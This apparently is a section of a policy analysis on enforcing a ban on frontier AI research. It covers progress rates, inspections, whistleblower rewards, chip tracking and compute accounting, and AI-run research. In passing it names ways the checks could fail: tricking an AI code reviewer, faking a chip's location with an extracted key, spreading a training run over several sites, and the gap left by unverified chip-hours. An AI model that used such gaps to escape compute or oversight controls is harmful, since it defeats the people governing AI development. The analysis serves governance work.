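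Catch-up progress is the right measure for copying an existing model cheaply, but a poor one for building a superintelligence in secret, because there would be no earlier superintelligence to imitate or distil. If a company had built a dangerous model before a ban began, however, the higher catch-up rates would be the ones to worry about.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data instead of better algorithms. If so, a ban on new architectures would miss most of the progress, and inspectors would have to decide which text datasets were too high in quality to allow.

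Past rates of improvement may also be a poor guide to what a small cluster would gain. Gundlach and colleagues follow a series of ever larger modern transformers. The models' efficiency improves by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but compared with an ordinary transformer of the same size, it stops improving after an initial twofold gain, because the design stays the same and only the scale changes. A group that could not obtain more chips could not scale up in this way, so it would not get the yearly improvement.

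Finally, all these rates come from years when companies spent heavily on research and many scientists published their results. A research ban is meant to lower the rates. The table's figure of 4.2 years is therefore an estimate of how long limits on training would hold if research continued, and opponents cannot use it to show that a research ban would fail that quickly.

Suppose a ban cuts research effort to 10 percent of its previous level, the top of Scher's range of 1 to 10 percent, and the yearly rate of progress (log r) falls in proportion. The hundredfold gain would then take 42 years instead of 4.2. Progress would probably slow less than this, because the last thousand researchers to join a field add less than the first thousand. If progress depends on the square root of effort, the gain would take about 13 years at 10 percent of the effort and 42 years at 1 percent. Nobody has measured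 how progress depends on effort in illegal research, but under either assumption, a ban that most people obeyed would keep the chip limits effective for years longer.

### Finding hidden research

Scher's paper on verification considers three kinds of violator. The most capable is a government running a secret project in data centres that inspectors don't know about. The second is an established company, known to the authorities and generally law-abiding. The third is a rogue academic or small group with few resources, who would make slow progress unless they found an entirely new approach. He lists 28 ways to discourage or catch them.

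| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans, review before publication |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checks for new methods in training runs, filters on what people ask models to do |
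| Spread of knowledge and models | 3 | Better security for secret algorithms and for models that can do AI research |

Companies would be the easiest to watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and an agency regulating AI could do the same at large laboratories. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only suspected violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had handed over all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

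To detect a secret government project, Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. He would model rewards on a scheme run by the US financial regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to informants and their families. For inspections, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors can visit any site at short notice and the host country cannot refuse. No country has requested such an inspection, so it is unclear how well one would work against a powerful state that is hiding something.

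Small groups are the hardest to find. Scher calls clusters of fewer than eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and he knows of no method that could reliably find them all. They don't emit anything like the CFC-11 that scientists measured in the air downwind of China. His best answer is to monitor the large declared clusters. A group that discovers a better method on a few hidden chips will want to use it in a large training run, and inspectors who review the code for that run can see that the method is new. This would not catch a government with a large secret data centre.

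Inspectors could also watch researchers instead of machines. Scher suggests that tens of thousands of researchers could advance frontier AI, although estimates range from thousands to tens of millions depending on whom one counts. An intelligence agency could manage tens of thousands, but that is still a lot of people to put under surveillance when most of them have done nothing wrong.

### Deterring most people or stopping everyone

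Scher's guess depends on credible enforcement. Even then, some people would continue the research, and how much it would help to deter everyone else depends on how AI progress happens.

If progress comes from many modest improvements, deterrence should work well. The innovations on Barnett's list came from companies and universities in at least seven countries, whose researchers could read one another's papers. Hidden groups could not safely share their results, so each would have to repeat much of the others' work. They could still use everything published before the ban, including all 36 innovations on the list.

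Deterrence works less well if one discovery could make a great difference. Imagine 100 hidden groups, each with a 1 percent chance every year of finding something as important as the transformer. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds in a given year is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or 63 percent. If enforcement leaves only ten groups, the probability falls to about 10 percent a year. Over ten years, however, it climbs back to 63 percent. Deterring nine groups out of ten makes the discovery take longer but does not prevent it.

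Cheap computing would defeat a research ban if a discovery alone were enough to cause harm, as Phil Zimmermann's PGP was enough to defeat the controls on encryption. But a new AI method normally has to go through a large training run first. As long as training a dangerous model takes more chips than anyone can hide, inspectors would have a second chance to stop a group that had broken the ban. A research ban can therefore work despite some violations, but only until a dangerous model can be trained on few enough chips to hide.

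### When AI systems do the research

The estimates so far assume that people do the research, but AI companies are trying to automate it. AI coding agents play a crucial role in AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues see as arguably an early stage of AI improving itself. Scher expects that by the time governments agreed on a ban, AI systems would probably do a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it.

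Hidden research would be much easier if AI could do the work. Today a secret project needs chips and skilled people, who can refuse to join, leave or inform the authorities. A project staffed by AI would need only the chips and a copy of a capable model. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, and the same model can run in many copies. Threats of prison would not deter the copies, so the guess that research effort would fall to 1 to 10 percent would no longer be much use.

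Chips might still hold the project back. The copies would need chips to test their ideas, and every chip running a copy is unavailable for experiments. If the most valuable methods show their benefits only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, thousands of copies sharing 16 chips would spend most of their time waiting. Experts disagree about how severe this shortage would be. Its severity matters more for a research ban than the exact rate of past progress, because it determines whether a small cluster with a good model could do serious research.

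Scher discusses several ways to keep such models out of reach. An agreement might cap computer code at 5 percent of a new model's training data and require the model to score poorly on tests of AI research. Chips might run only approved models. None of these methods is reliable yet. Nobody can currently prove that a model lacks an ability, since a better prompt or extra training may bring it out, and companies' security would probably not stop a determined government from stealing a model. Limits on new models would also come too late if capable ones had already spread.

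Watching an AI system do research raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching a person do it, so inspectors could use a filter to scan everything the system writes. But on a public service the filter would also scan what users type, which raises much of the same privacy problem.

### Controlling chips instead of ideas

Hidden research is hard to find, so many people who want to limit AI would rather control chips, much as nuclear inspectors count material instead of policing bomb designs. Officials would then not have to decide which ideas are dangerous.

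*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Several servers could also work out roughly where a future chip is by timing its replies to their signals, since replies from farther away take longer. This depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

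Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were doing. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting system in which the owner records every job and inspectors verify enough of the records to show that the unverified time is too short for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to verify nearly all the chip-hours. A thousand H100s provide 720,000 chip-hours in thirty days. If inspectors verify 99 percent of them, the other 7,200 still allow about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP at half speed, which is above the draft agreement's monitoring threshold.

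New ways of training across many sites are harder to deal with. Several data centres of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train one large model together without any of them looking suspicious. One proposed solution is to let chips exchange data quickly within a small group but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection is enough for answering users, because answers are short, but not for training, which requires distant chips to keep exchanging very large sets of numbers. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing equipment, but most of the other technical methods they describe are years from being ready.

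Deciding which chips to control will also become harder. The graphics card in a gaming computer does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI chip, though much less efficiently for large models. A rule can separate the two by performance, as American export rules do. But as ordinary hardware improves, more of it will exceed any fixed threshold, and governments would have to choose between raising the threshold and regulating home computers.

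Barnett finds that only very tight caps on compute would slow research dramatically, while Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could slow progress substantially. These views are compatible, because researchers under a cap could keep making many small discoveries but miss the few that bring the largest gains. Stopping the small discoveries as well would take severe caps. One of Barnett's example budgets, 10²¹ FLOP a month, is less than a single H100 provides at half speed. Enforcing it would mean supervising ordinary university laboratories.

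How much a research ban would add to chip controls therefore depends on how long a halt has to last. If training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ FLOP today and efficiency improves threefold a year, it will be about seven and a half years before 16 H100s are enough, even with research continuing at full speed. A five-year pause could therefore rely on chip controls alone if inspectors found all the large clusters. A halt lasting decades, as MIRI has in mind, would also need something to slow the search for better methods.
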